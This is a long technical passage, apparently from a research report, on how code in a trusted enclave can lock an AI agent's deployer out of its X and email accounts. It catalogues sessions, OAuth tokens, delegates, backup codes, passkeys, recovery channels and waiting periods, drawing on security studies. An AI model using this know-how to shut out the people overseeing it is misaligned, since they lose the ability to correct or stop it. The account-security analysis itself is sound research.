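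$$\Gamma(\text{administrator}, m, t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < 7 \text{ days} \\ 1 & \text{if } t \geq 7 \text{ days} \end{cases}$$

A follower can read this rule in the code, and attestation confirms that the enclave runs it. But when the deployer's laptop presents an old cookie, X decides whether to accept it without consulting $\Gamma$. An announced seven-day delay therefore has value only if the hidden access paths are closed, since otherwise the deployer could log in with Google on the first day.

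The rule could also be much narrower than TEE_HEE's. The enclave could keep the password instead of printing it, and carry out a few requests from the administrator, such as deleting a post or pausing the agent, while refusing to publish anything the administrator wrote. It could record each request in a public log.

Upgrades need the same scrutiny. Austgen and colleagues define a second function, $\beta$, which determines who may replace one rule with another. A developer who spoke to Hu and colleagues described a system in which a single key, a group of keys or a vote can govern updates to an agent. If one person holds the single key, and the new version inherits the old one's secrets, that person can install a version that prints the password. A deployer who mentions the lockout but not the upgrade key has left this way back undisclosed, though anyone who examines $\beta$ could find it.

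### The facts that divide the three views

Some of this disagreement is about values. A person who thinks that somebody must always be able to correct an agent will object to a perfect lockout because it is perfect. Much of the rest comes down to how platforms behave, and four questions matter most:

1. Can the enclave end credentials that the platform has already issued, such as cookies and OAuth tokens? If some of them outlast everything a logged-in user can do, a lockout will fail on many accounts with a history, and signing each post is the safer claim.
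2. Can it close the recovery channels? If a platform insists on keeping a phone number on file, the builder has to put the number out of the deployer's reach or declare it.
3. Can it see what is left? If it can't, the case for a declared way back suffers along with the case for a lockout, since followers couldn't tell whether the deployer was using a hidden path in the meantime.
4. Can the platform hand the account back to the deployer? If its staff can do so on request, no code in the enclave can make the lockout complete. The deployer then has a way back whether or not anybody planned one, and the platform decides when it opens.

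## Live sessions, OAuth tokens and app passwords

A platform checks a password only when somebody logs in. It then issues a second credential, which the browser or app presents with every later request. Changing the password doesn't by itself affect credentials issued under the old one, so a deployer who doesn't know the new password can still be logged in.

### How a platform checks what it has issued

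Many platforms keep a record of each login. The browser holds a long random identifier in a cookie, and the server looks for a matching record on every request. If the platform deletes the record, the next request fails.

Other platforms write the account's name and an expiry time into a token and sign it. A server accepts the token at time $t$ if

$$\text{Ver}(pk, \text{token}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad t < t_{\text{expiry}}$$

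where $\text{Ver}$ is a signature check with the platform's public key $pk$. The server doesn't have to look anything up, which makes the check fast, but there is also no record to delete. To end such a token early, the platform has to keep a list of canceled tokens and consult it each time.

Neither check involves the password. A platform that wants a password change to end old logins has to build that in. It can delete all of the account's session records when the password changes, or it can store the time of the last change, $t_{\text{pw}}$, and accept only credentials with

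$$t_{\text{issued}} \geq t_{\text{pw}}$$

When a user approves an outside app through OAuth, the platform gives the app another credential, an access token, which the app sends with each request. In OAuth 2.0, the newer version of the standard, access tokens are usually short-lived. An app that needs longer access also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. According to X, its OAuth 2.0 access tokens last two hours by default, and an app receives a refresh token only if it requested a permission called "offline.access". Under the OAuth standards, each platform decides whether a password change cancels any of these tokens.

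Revocation can also take time. If a platform cancels an app's refresh token at time $t_r$ but lets existing access tokens expire on their own, the app may keep working until $t_r + L$, where $L$ is the lifetime of an access token. With two-hour tokens, an app that the enclave disconnects at noon could still post at 1:55.

Ordinary logouts can be slow or incomplete as well:

- OpenAI's *How do I log out of all of my devices?* warns ChatGPT users that logging out everywhere may take up to 30 minutes.
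- Metricool, a service for scheduling social media posts, closes browser sessions within 15 minutes of a password change but leaves its mobile app logged in.
- In the chat program Zulip, a password reset logs the user out of browsers and desktop apps. According to Zulip's *Logging out*, ending mobile logins takes a reset of the account's API key.
- Auth0 supplies login systems to other companies. In Auth0's *User is Not Logged Out after Password Reset*, an undated forum answer, the company explained that it had no built-in way to end all of a user's sessions and suggested giving sessions and tokens short lifetimes.

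In a handover, even a 15-minute delay would give the deployer time to connect a new app.

### How often old sessions survived in 2021

Sudhodanan and Paverd measured how common surviving sessions were. Between January and June 2021, they went through the 150 most popular websites in the Alexa ranking by hand and tested 75. They skipped the rest, most often because a site closely resembled one already tested (21 sites) or had demanding sign-up requirements, such as a phone number in a particular country (17). They opened new accounts for every test, played both attacker and victim, and repeated each successful attack with another set of new accounts to rule out a mistake. They ran 252 tests across five types of attack and found 56 vulnerabilities.

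In the session test, the attacker logged in and kept the session active while the victim recovered the account, normally by resetting the password. The attacker's session still worked at 19 (26%) of the 74 services where the test was possible. This attack succeeded at more services than any other.

That figure probably overstates how many services left existing access in place after a password change. At five of the 19, the attack could succeed without a password reset, for example because the victim could get in through a one-time link, so those results don't show what a new password would have done. The other 14 make up 19% of the services tested.

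The test also differs from a handover because the victim reset a forgotten password by email, whereas an enclave normally uses the settings page to change a password it knows. A platform can treat the two differently. LinkedIn's settings offered to end other sessions during a password change, but the option was unselected by default. LinkedIn made ending them the default after Sudhodanan and Paverd reported this in June 2021. WordPress.com kept old sessions open after the password changed, potentially for as long as somebody kept them active. It marked the reports "Not Applicable", and the study mentions no fix.

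These results are more than five years old, and Sudhodanan and Paverd hoped that their disclosures had already reduced the number of vulnerable services. The LinkedIn case is still useful to a builder because a script that changed the password there without ticking the checkbox would have left the deployer logged in.

### Sessions on X

According to X's *How to reset a lost or forgotten password*, a user who changes the password while logged in is now "logged out of all your active X sessions" except the one used to change it. If X applies this rule reliably, the laptop in the example account loses access as soon as the enclave submits the new password. Marlin's published steps don't include ending sessions, but that omission would then do no harm.

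The company hasn't always had this rule, or always managed to apply it. In 2014, Twitter told users that a new password would not log them out of its iPhone and Android apps, and that they had to revoke the app's access in their settings. In September 2022, it disclosed that some accounts had stayed logged in on mobile devices after their owners reset the password (Twitter, 2022). The bug came from a 2021 change to the reset system. Browser sessions had closed properly, so the example deployer would have been logged out on a laptop but might have kept access through a phone app. Twitter logged out everyone it could identify as possibly affected.

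An enclave can guard against a bug like this by also ending the sessions directly. In 2019, Twitter listed each active session with its location and login time, and offered a button marked "Log out all other sessions". This step takes the program little work. A logged-out device can't post or reply, but it may keep private messages it has already stored, so the deployer might still be able to read old conversations.

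X's own mobile app may also appear among the connected apps. In its current instructions for iPhones and iPads, X describes logging out by revoking access for "X for iPhone" or "X for iPad" in the Apps tab. A program that removed only unfamiliar outside apps might miss that entry.

### Connected apps on X

The scheduling app in the example account is harder to remove than the laptop. According to X's *OAuth FAQ*, an access token stops working if the user revokes the app in the account settings or if X suspends the app, but the FAQ doesn't list a password change. Tokens issued under OAuth 1.0a, the older version of the standard, also have no expiry date, according to X's *Obtaining Access Tokens using 3-legged OAuth flow*.

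The Register's *Twitter fanatic glimpses dark side of OAuth*, from Twitter's early years, reports that Terence Eden changed his password after Twitter warned him that somebody might have broken into his account. The websites he had connected could still use the account after the change.

X's *Help with my compromised account* suggests instead that "changing your password and/or revoking connections" will stop an app that behaves strangely. But X's checklist for securing an account treats the two as separate steps. The looser wording may also refer to apps that log in with the user's actual password, which a new password would stop. The FAQ addresses tokens directly, so a builder should assume that the scheduling app's token still works after a password change.

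The enclave therefore has to disconnect the app. It can't do so through X's API, because X designed the revocation calls for the apps themselves. X's *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Code Flow with PKCE* makes this explicit for the newer tokens, and the call must also include the token. For the older ones, X requires a request made with the token being revoked. Only the scheduling company has its token, so the enclave has to log in as the account's owner and revoke the access on the connected apps page.

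Until the enclave does this, the deployer can publish new posts under the agent's name from the scheduling app. Changing the X password doesn't affect the deployer's separate login at the scheduling company. According to X's *Apps*, an OAuth 1.0a app with read and write permission can post, delete posts, like, repost and follow other accounts, but needs a further permission for private messages. The deployer could use such an app to impersonate the agent, but not to change the account's password.

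### A mailbox at Google

The mailbox attached to the X account has its own sessions, tokens and passwords. They matter because X sends password reset codes to that mailbox, and each code is valid for 60 minutes. Suppose the example deployer uses Gmail and the enclave changes both the Google and X passwords.

According to Google, a password change signs the user out everywhere except on devices used to verify sign-ins, some devices with third-party apps that have access to the account, and some home devices. The first exception is a serious problem here, because a phone the deployer has used to approve Google logins may stay signed in after the enclave changes the password. If Gmail works on that phone, the deployer can request a reset code from X, read it and take back the X account. The enclave would have to sign the phone out separately or avoid Google, as TEE_HEE's builders and Marlin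 did.

Outside mail programs usually connect to Gmail with OAuth tokens. Google announced in 2016 that it would cancel these tokens when a user changed the password, and *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* confirms that this covers both access tokens and refresh tokens. Two exceptions matter for a handover. A mail program already connected through IMAP, a common protocol for reading mail, can stay connected until its access token expires, usually within an hour. Programs built on Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its own services, keep their access even if they read mail.

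The enclave can avoid the IMAP exception by waiting an hour before relying on the mailbox, but waiting doesn't remove the Apps Script exception. A deployer who had set up a script to process incoming mail, perhaps for an innocent reason, could still receive copies of reset messages months later. When Google (2016) announced the policy, it warned administrators not to rely on password changes alone for security.

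Notebookcheck's *Your new Google password does not lock out the old apps* (September 2026) reports, based on Google's developer documentation, that a password change ends an app's access only if that access includes Gmail. Apps connected only to Photos, Calendar, Contacts or Drive stay connected. These apps cannot read a reset code from the inbox, but if an agent takes its instructions from a document in Drive, an app with permission to edit that document could change what the agent posts.

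### App passwords

A deployer who saved an app password for a mail program could keep reading the agent's mail without the main password or a two-factor code if the provider kept the app password valid after the main password changed.

Google has published conflicting statements on whether a password change revokes app passwords. Its document on OAuth tokens says that a password change currently has no effect on them and that Google will announce it if that changes. Google's *Sign in with app passwords* says that they are revoked. One user's experience supports revocation. Shallow Thoughts' *Gmail with an App Password* reports that every app password stopped working after a Gmail password change, with an error message that gave no hint of the cause.

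Google probably now revokes app passwords when the account password changes, and the other document is probably out of date. Google may instead treat company accounts differently from personal ones. A program can avoid depending on either explanation by deleting all app passwords itself and then checking the list again. At a provider that doesn't revoke them automatically, the program has to do this before it relies on the mailbox.

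### People who have their own access

X's Delegate feature lets an account's owner share it with other X users, who log in with their own usernames and passwords and then switch to the shared account. According to X's *How to use the Delegate feature*, a contributor can post, delete posts and send private messages. An admin can do all of this and also invite or remove other people. Neither can change the account's password, phone number or login verification settings.

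X states that delegates don't lose access when the owner changes the password. A deployer could add their personal account as an admin delegate of the agent's account before the handover, then keep posting as the agent from their own login after the enclave replaces the password. Ending the agent account's sessions might not help, since the deployer is logged in to a different account.

Neither TEE_HEE's five requirements nor Marlin's five guarantees mention delegates. This is probably a larger gap than the scheduling app's token would be, because a delegate can read and send private messages as well as post. The program can easily close it by removing each member from the list X shows the owner.

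An admin can invite a second account while the program is removing the first, so the program should check the member list again once all the admins are gone. A new delegate gets access only after accepting an invitation, and X doesn't explain how long an unanswered invitation lasts or whether changing the password cancels it. The deployer could invite a friend's account before the handover and ask the friend to accept afterward. If pending invitations don't appear on the member list, the program could remove every name there and still miss this invitation.

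X also describes a "teams" feature in X Pro that has the same three roles. A program that handles delegates should check whether team members appear in the delegate list or in a separate one.

X has no role limited to deleting posts. If a builder openly keeps a contributor on the account to delete harmful posts, that person could also publish.

### The developer app behind the agent's token

An agent that posts through X's API needs its own token, and X issues tokens only to registered developer apps. The deployer often registers the app, and what they can do with it depends on which X account they used to register it.

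If the deployer registered the app from a personal X account, they hold its API key and secret, which X's *API Key and Secret* compares to a username and password for the app. To act for a particular user under OAuth 1.0a, a program needs both of these and that user's access token. The agent's access token is in the enclave. The app also comes with an access token for its owner's account, but the owner here is the deployer, so that token can only be used to post as the deployer. Owning the app therefore doesn't let the deployer act for the agent unless they already have a copy of the agent's token.

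Control of the X developer account lets the deployer interrupt the agent. According to X, generating new keys automatically invalidates the old ones, so the keys stored in the enclave would stop working. X also lets developers delete apps. Sun and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the Bobu show, where the developer account's owner could have stopped the performance by revoking the keys. They suggested account encumbrance as a possible remedy. An agent that also holds its account's password is less exposed, since it could post through the browser or register another app if its code allows this.

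If the deployer instead registered the app from the agent's own X account, as Marlin's team did, the app owner's access token posts as the agent. X displays an app's credentials only once, but the deployer could have saved a copy then. That copy would work without the X password and wouldn't expire. Marlin regenerates the keys and tokens to invalidate any such copy, an essential step in its lockout.

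Marlin's program can do this because people log in to X's developer site with their X accounts, so whoever controls the agent's X password also controls the app. Older documentation from X mentions developer accounts that belong to a team, whose members have different roles, so someone else might also be able to manage the app. Marlin's verification endpoint checks the number and name of the apps but not who else can manage them, so a program should make sure that the deployer isn't still a member of such a team.

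If the deployer authorized the agent's app during testing before the handover and saved the token, the enclave could later authorize the same app and receive the same token. X notes that under OAuth 1.0a, once an app invalidates a token, the next authorization produces a different one. This implies that an app that doesn't invalidate its old token may receive it again. The list of connected apps would show only the agent's own app, so checking for unfamiliar apps would not reveal the deployer's access.

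The program can prevent this by revoking all apps, including the one it plans to use, before requesting its token. TEE_HEE's published flow follows this order. If the deployer hands over the old token at the start, the program could also test whether the revocation worked. X returns the error "Invalid or expired token" when a request uses a canceled token, and the program could record that error as evidence. This would be stronger evidence than a report that a button worked, but it would cover only the tokens the deployer chose to hand over.

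### Verdicts for the example account

Suppose the example deployer uses Gmail and has the laptop session and scheduling app described earlier. The deployer has also made a personal account an admin and used it to register the agent's developer app. The enclave then changes both the X and Google passwords.

| Access path | After the two password changes | What the enclave still has to do | Verdict |
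|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop session on X | Ends, under X's current rule | End all other sessions as a precaution | Closed, if X applies its rule correctly |
| Scheduling app's token | Survives | Revoke the app in the account settings | Open until the enclave revokes it |
| Phone signed in to Gmail | May survive if it verifies logins | Sign the phone out or move to another mailbox | The most dangerous, because the deployer could reset the X password |
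| App password for Gmail | Probably ends | Delete any that remain | Probably closed |
| Personal account as admin | Survives | Remove it and check for other members and invitations | Open in both published designs |
| Developer app | Survives | Register a new app from the agent's account | Lets the deployer interrupt the agent but not post as it |

The enclave should close these paths in an order that stops the deployer from using one to restore another. It should first secure the mailbox, including the phone, then change the X password and end the other sessions. Next it should remove the delegates and revoke every connected app before authorizing its own. Because some logouts take effect late, it should then wait and check the lists of sessions, apps and delegates again before issuing the attestation quote.

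## Backup codes, phone numbers, recovery emails and linked logins

Once the enclave has ended the old sessions and revoked the old tokens, the deployer has to log in again. The old password no longer works, but platforms also accept other proof of identity and let users reset forgotten passwords. A linked Google account may be enough to log in, while a backup code helps only if the deployer can also reset the password.

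### Backup codes and copied second factors

With two-factor login on, X asks for the password and then for a code from a text message or authenticator app, or a physical security key. X accepts a backup code in place of that second step. The example deployer has a backup code in a screenshot, but would have to enter the new password before using it.

X allows up to five active backup codes, so generating a new code doesn't necessarily cancel the old one. X tells users to enter codes in the order they generated them, because entering one out of order invalidates all the earlier ones. The program in the enclave can therefore generate a new code and log in with it from a second browser window, which should invalidate the deployer's older code. X warns that a code entered out of order may produce an error, so the program should stay logged in elsewhere while it tries this. If the deployer hands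 over the screenshot, the program can enter the old code and record the error that X shows for inactive codes.

Temporary passwords are a smaller problem. X issues them for apps and devices that require an X password but can't accept a two-factor code, and they expire after an hour. A deployer who generated one just before the handover might log in with it during the next hour, if the password change didn't cancel it. The program should end all other sessions again once the hour is over. X can also text a temporary password to the phone on file, which is a reason to remove the number early.

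An authenticator app is easier to copy than it looks. At enrollment, the app and the platform agree on a secret $k$, usually when the app scans a QR code. From then on, both calculate a short code from the secret and the time $t$ in seconds:

$$\text{code}(t) = f(k, \lfloor t/30 \rfloor)$$

The calculation doesn't depend on the device, so two phones that scanned the same QR code show the same digits, and anyone with a screenshot of it can generate them too. The enclave has to turn off the authenticator method and enroll again with a new secret that only it receives. X's own mobile app also holds a key for generating login codes, and X advises people changing iPhones to preserve it in an encrypted backup, so the deployer's old backups may contain a copy. Security keys are easier to remove because X lists them on a settings page where the owner can delete each one.

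In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter examined login and password reset at 50 major websites between August and October 2024. Every site that supported authenticator apps also offered backup codes, which users can write down and enter in place of a second factor. They point out that people who save these codes next to their passwords have put both factors in one place.

### Passkeys

With a passkey, the user's device holds a private key, the platform stores the matching public key, and the device logs in by signing a message from the platform. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 14 sites that supported both passkeys and two-factor login accepted a passkey alone even with two-factor login on, while the other four asked for another factor. The deployer could therefore use a passkey it registered before the handover to log in without the new password.

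Passkeys are also easy to copy. Apple, Google and many password managers sync them between devices, and some let people share them. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) advises owners to treat a shared passkey as permanently shared, because the other person can extract it from the password manager before losing access. *SoK* (2024), a survey of web login methods, criticizes the standard behind passkeys for lacking a satisfactory way to revoke them everywhere at once.

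An enclave doesn't have to find the copies, though. They all contain the same private key, so if the platform deletes the public key, every copy stops working. The platform must list its users' passkeys and actually delete them on request. In *A Framework for Abusability Analysis*, Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues examined 19 services from the standpoint of people whose partner or relative has had access to their phone. Someone who knew the phone's PIN could copy a passkey to another device after handling the phone only once. At CVS, TikTok and Porkbun, the researchers found no way for the victim to detect or revoke the copy. If those services haven't changed, code in an enclave would face the same limits, since it uses the same settings pages.

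### Phone numbers

A phone number can serve both as a second factor and as a way to reset the password, and a platform that uses it for both loses the benefit of two-factor login. Let $P$ stand for the current password and $S$ for access to text messages. Using the notation of Wang and colleagues, with "Account" for access to the account, such a platform has two rules:

$$\text{Account} \Leftarrow P \land S, \qquad P \Leftarrow S$$

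The symbol $\land$ means "and", and the arrow means that the right side is enough to obtain the left. Since $S$ is enough to obtain $P$, the first rule becomes $S \land S$, which is just $S$. So the phone alone opens the account, even though the settings page shows two-factor login as on.

Of the 33 sites that offered two-factor login, nine accepted a text message alone, six accepted email alone and two accepted an authenticator app alone. Twelve sites (36%) had at least one of these weaknesses, and some had more than one. This count excludes passkeys.

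The example deployer could get in with their SIM card if X followed the same two rules. The enclave can't disable the card, so it has to remove the number from the account. On X, if text messages are the only second factor, deleting the number also turns off two-factor login, and a single password reset by email may then be enough to get in. The enclave can avoid this by enrolling its own authenticator secret before deleting the number. According to X's instructions, that method requires a confirmed email address but no phone number.

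If a platform requires a phone number, a builder could rent one from an internet phone service and keep the login for that service in the enclave. But that account would also have a password and recovery channels, and the number would be no safer than the deployer's until the enclave had secured them all.

### Linked Google and Apple logins

If the enclave leaves the example deployer's Google account linked, the deployer can still log in to X without the password, because Google verifies their identity.

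In 2021, Sudhodanan and Paverd tested whether an attacker who had linked their own login to a victim's account could still get in after the victim reset the password. The attacker could do so at 12 of the 49 services (24%) where the test was possible.

In a variant of the attack, the leftover identifier is a phone number or a second email address. Instagram was vulnerable to this in 2021. The attacker's phone number stayed on the account after the victim recovered the account, and Instagram texted a one-time login link to that number. When Sudhodanan and Paverd reported the problem, Instagram noted that users were responsible for checking their profiles for identifiers they didn't recognize. The attacker never had to change the password, so the victim could keep using the account without noticing anything. An agent might likewise keep posting while its deployer occasionally logged in to read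 its messages.

The enclave should remove every linked login and then check the account's email address. Some services attach a Google login to an existing account whenever the two email addresses match. On such a service, a deployer who still controlled a Google account with the address on file could log in again after the link was removed. Google was the most common login provider Sudhodanan and Paverd encountered, at 40 websites, followed by Facebook at 32 and Apple at 18. Apple can give a website a relay address that forwards mail to the user's real mailbox. If the deployer opened the account this way, the relay address belongs to the deployer's Apple account, so the enclave has to replace the address as well as remove the link.

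### An unfinished change of email address

Before the handover, the example deployer also requested a change to a second email address but didn't confirm it. If they open X's message a week later, click "Confirm now" and X still accepts the link, the second address becomes the one on file. The deployer can then request a password reset, receive the code at that address and take over the account.

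Sudhodanan and Paverd found that 11 of 72 services (15%) allowed this. At three of the 11, the link worked only in a browser that was already logged in to the account, so the attacker also had to get the victim to open it. This is easier with an AI agent, which could confirm the deployer's change of address if it opens links from strangers in the same browser it uses for X. A builder can prevent this by giving the agent a separate browser for reading the web, or by having it post only through the API, as TEE_HEE did.

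Dropbox displayed a pending change in the account with an option to cancel it, so a program could have found and removed it. LinkedIn told Sudhodanan and Paverd that its links expired after a limited time and that it asked users to log in again if their last login wasn't recent. If a platform doesn't show pending changes, it is safest to wait until any old link must have expired before claiming a lockout.

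### The mailbox as a second account

A mailbox is the most useful thing a deployer can keep. At the 49 sites where Wang and colleagues could log in with a single factor, email alone opened 8 directly and 44 (90%) when password resets were included. Even with two-factor login turned on, 18 of the 33 sites that offered it still let users reset the password by email alone, although most then asked for a second factor at login.

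Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities*, studied password changes and resets at 111 popular websites. Of the 109 that offered a reset, 51 logged the user in automatically afterward, and 45 sent no notice that the password had changed. Even where a site emails a notice, a deployer who controls the mailbox can delete it.

The mailbox is also an account, with its own password, second factors and recovery channels. Suppose the agent's X account uses a Gmail address, and the deployer's phone number is the recovery phone at Google. Even if the enclave changes both passwords and removes the phone number from X, the deployer could recover Gmail with a code sent by text, ask X for a password reset and read X's code in the inbox.

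A forwarding rule is harder to notice because the deployer never has to log in to the mailbox. The rule sends a copy of each incoming message to an outside address, even after the password changes. A filter can forward only the messages from X and move the originals out of the inbox. Infopackets' *Gmail Hacked?*, an advice article, recommends checking for suspicious filters and forwarding after regaining a Gmail account and changing its password. Neither TEE_HEE's five requirements nor the steps that Marlin published mention forwarding. A deployer who had set up a rule could request a reset from X and read the code at the outside address, even if nobody outside the enclave could open the mailbox. The program can prevent this by deleting all filters and forwarding addresses before it changes anything on X.

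### Choosing a mailbox

The Cock.li mailbox that TEE_HEE's builders used had no recovery option for either the deployer or the enclave. If the enclave loses the password to such a mailbox, no one can get back into it.

Marlin chose Tuta, which gives the enclave a spare credential because the program regenerates the recovery phrase and can store the new one. With either provider, a follower still has to trust the company that runs the mail server.

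The deployer can read the disposable mailbox used in *Oyster twitter agent* until it expires, so the program should wait until then before claiming that the deployer is locked out. After that, the agent can't receive mail either, which is a problem if X requires an emailed code. Of the 96 sites where Krause and colleagues tested a password change, 19 required an emailed code at login because the attempt looked unusual. An agent logging in from a data center could easily trigger such a check.

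TEE_HEE's builders also considered running an email server inside the enclave. That would remove the email company, but the server would need a domain name, which somebody has to register with a domain registrar. Whoever controls the registrar account can usually change the public records that specify where the domain's mail is delivered. A deployer who kept that account could direct the agent's mail to a new server and request a reset from X. The enclave's server would be untouched but would stop receiving messages.

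The enclave therefore also has to take over the registrar account, including its password, phone number, passkeys and contact address. At one registrar, Porkbun, Daffalla and colleagues found no way to revoke a copied passkey. If the contact address is at an outside provider, the enclave has another mailbox to take over. If it is at the agent's own domain, a fault with the domain could cut the enclave off from the messages it needs to fix the fault. Someone also has to renew the domain, because a stranger who registers it after it expires would receive the agent's mail. For most agents, a mailbox at Tuta or Cock.li seems better than one at their own domain.

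### Waiting periods after a change

Some large providers keep accepting old contact details for account recovery for a while after someone removes them. This helps victims of account theft, since a thief will usually replace the recovery phone and email first. But an enclave taking over a mailbox also replaces these details, so the deployer has time to use the old ones to undo the handover.

Google's *Set up recovery options* warns that Google may send codes to the old contact details for seven days after a change. For a Microsoft account, the period is 30 days. According to Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?*, a removed verification method keeps working until the period ends, and anyone who can sign in to the account's security page can cancel the removal. Microsoft's *What does "Security info change is still pending" mean?* describes a stricter rule for users who replace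 all their contact details at once.

| Change made by the enclave | What happens in the meantime | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a recovery phone or email at Google | Google may send codes to the old one | 7 days |
| Adds a recovery phone at Google | The new number may not work yet | Up to 7 days |
| Removes one verification method at Microsoft | The old method still works, and the removal is reversible | 30 days |
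| Replaces all contact details at Microsoft | Microsoft restricts the account and alerts the old contacts | 30 days |

The enclave would have to change the password before Microsoft's restricted period begins, because during that period it could read its Outlook mail but couldn't change the password. If two-factor verification was on, it couldn't use the mailbox at all during the period. Canceling the change of contact details requires access to the account's contact details, probably the old ones, which the deployer controls.

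At Google, the handover could take longer than seven days. Google may refuse to change recovery details from an unfamiliar device or location, and suggests trying again from the same device the following week. An enclave refused in this way might need one week to gain permission and another for the old phone number to stop working. Google says a trusted passkey or security key may speed up its acceptance of a new number, but doesn't promise that the old one will stop working sooner.

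Google also lets users name recovery contacts who can help them get back into their accounts. An invitation expires after seven days, and a contact who accepts must wait another seven before helping. If the deployer invited a friend the day before the handover and the friend accepted on the last possible day, the friend could help the deployer recover the mailbox about 13 days after the handover. The enclave can delete contacts in the account's security settings and should check for new ones after the first week.

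A recovery request can also be pending when the enclave takes over. According to Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*, Google delays some requests and then, if it decides that the requester owns the account, emails a password reset link that is valid for seven days. A deployer who made the request before the handover might receive the link afterward, unless the enclave's changes canceled the request.

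An enclave can handle fixed waiting periods by delaying its announcement. If it removes the last old contact at time $t_r$ and the provider's waiting period is $W$, it should wait until $t_r + W$ to issue an attestation quote claiming a lockout. Some agents would have little time left after the announcement. TEE_HEE kept its credentials for only seven days, and with a Gmail mailbox, the deployers' old recovery phone might have worked the whole week. Marlin's published example ran for one hour.

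### Account access graphs

With this many channels, it's easy to overlook a combination. *User Account Access Graphs* (2019) introduced a method for drawing a person's accounts, devices and credentials together with the ways in which each one opens others. A graph has the form

$$G = (V, E, C), \qquad E \subseteq V \times V \times C$$

where $V$ contains the accounts, devices and credentials, $C$ is a set of colors, and $E$ contains colored arrows. An arrow from a password to an account means that the password helps open it. If several arrows of the same color lead to an account, a person needs everything at the other end of them. Arrows of different colors are alternatives.

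Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, describe an email account with a password and recovery by text message. The phone shows incoming texts on its locked screen, so a thief who has it can recover the account without the password or the phone's PIN. They say an account has a backdoor if an attacker can get in through a recovery method but not through the main login methods alone. By this definition, a mailbox has a backdoor after its password changes if the deployer's phone is still set up for recovery.

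Hammann and colleagues drew such graphs for 20 people and interviewed them about the results. The participants weren't fully aware of how their accounts were connected and underestimated the importance of some accounts and devices. So even an honest deployer who tries to list every way into an agent's account may miss some.

The original account access graphs are fixed, but a handover changes who can reach each item. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, adds a record of who currently has access to each item and operations that add or remove access. *PyTac* (Cooper, 2024) describes a program that carries out these operations in sequence. A builder could use such a tool to check a planned handover before running it on a real account.

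*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) uses the graphs to score real accounts. A login that needs several credentials gets the score of the hardest one to obtain, and a login that accepts any of several gets the score of the easiest. Recovery mailboxes got the lowest security score because they weren't examined individually. Scoring is simpler for a handover, because the deployer either has a credential or doesn't. The enclave can block a login that needs several credentials by taking away one of them, but if any one of them would work, it has to take away all of them.

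### The example account as a formula

The same information fits into a formula. Suppose that X resets passwords by text or email, that a linked Google login bypasses the second factor, and that the old confirmation link still works without a login. X may be stricter on any of these points. Suppose also that the linked Google account is the deployer's personal one, separate from the agent's Gmail. Besides $P$ and $S$, the formula needs four letters:

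- $B$ is an active backup code;
- $G$ is the linked Google account;
- $M$ is access to mail at the address on file;
- $N$ is the unopened message that confirms the change of email.

With $\lor$ for "or", the rules before the handover are

$$\text{Account} \Leftarrow \big(P \land (S \lor B)\big) \lor G, \qquad P \Leftarrow M \lor S, \qquad M \Leftarrow N$$

The deployer can obtain a new password through $M$, $N$ or $S$. Putting these in place of $P$ and simplifying gives

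$$\text{Account} \Leftarrow S \lor G \lor \big(B \land (P \lor M \lor N)\big)$$

The phone or the linked Google account opens the account alone. The mailbox and the unopened message each need the backup code as well.

Suppose the enclave changes the X password, then clears the X account by deleting the phone number and unlinking Google, but the pending change of email may not appear in the settings. The enclave then clears the Gmail account by changing its password, removing forwarding and replacing the recovery phone ($R$ in the table).

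| Stage | What opens the account | What the deployer can still use |
|---|---|---|
| After the X password change | $S \lor G \lor (B \land (P \lor M \lor N))$ | The phone, the Google account, or the backup code with either the mailbox or the unopened message |
| After clearing X | $P \lor M \lor N$ | The mailbox or the unopened message |
| After clearing the mailbox too | $P \lor M \lor N$, with $M \Leftarrow R$ for up to 7 days | The unopened message, and the old recovery phone for up to a week |
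| After a week, with the email change canceled or expired | $P \lor M$ | None of these |

In the second row, deleting the phone number while clearing X also turned off two-factor login, so the deployer no longer needs the backup code and can get in with the mailbox alone. TEE_HEE's order avoids this because the mailbox comes first.

A stronger solution is for the enclave to set up its own authenticator secret, $A$, before it deletes the phone number. If it also cancels the old backup code and unlinks Google, the rule becomes

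$$\text{Account} \Leftarrow A \land (P \lor M \lor N)$$

leaving out any new backup code, which the enclave would also keep to itself. The deployer has $M$ and $N$ but not $A$, so they can't log in even if the enclave never secures the mailbox. This depends on X still asking for the second factor after a password reset. At six of the 33 sites in the study by Wang and colleagues, email alone was enough despite two-factor login, but X's published list of second factors doesn't include email.

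Neither TEE_HEE's requirements nor Marlin's steps include an authenticator secret held by the enclave. Such a secret would be a useful second barrier, especially during a waiting period when the old recovery phone might still be used to get into the mailbox. With it in place, a deployer who got into the mailbox could reset the X password and perhaps log the agent out, but couldn't log in to post in its place.

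## Whether the enclave can find every remaining path

An enclave can remove a linked login or an old phone number only if it can detect that the account has one. It checks as any user would, by logging in and reading the pages that list the account's devices, sessions and recent changes, along with any notices the platform sends. Researchers call these pages and notices account security interfaces. If they omit a way into the account, the enclave's code will leave it in place and accurately report that it found nothing.

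### How complete the pages are

*Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure* (Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of these pages, examined 100 popular websites between May 2024 and July 2025. The researchers opened an account on each site and spent up to 30 minutes looking for anything that could help a user notice somebody else's access. They found 200 such pages and notices on 71 sites. The other 29, including TikTok, WordPress.com and Medium, showed nothing about access, so an enclave taking over an account there would have no session list to read.

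On the 71 sites, the researchers played both the account's owner and an intruder who disguised their computer's type and location. The intruder logged in and out once, then logged in again and stayed logged in. The owner did the same. With the login that created the account, this made five sessions, two of them still open. The researchers then read every page as the owner and compared what it showed with what they had done.

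The pages stayed empty at six sites and showed only dates and times at four. Together with the 29 sites that had no pages, at least 39 of the 100 sites gave too little information to detect a second device. The other 61 showed something about the device or its location, but at 41 of them the intruder could falsify or suppress everything except the date and time.

| Best clue on the site's pages | Sites, taking the pages at face value | Sites, counting only clues the intruder couldn't falsify |
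|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Date and time | 4 | 45 |
| Location | 4 | 1 |
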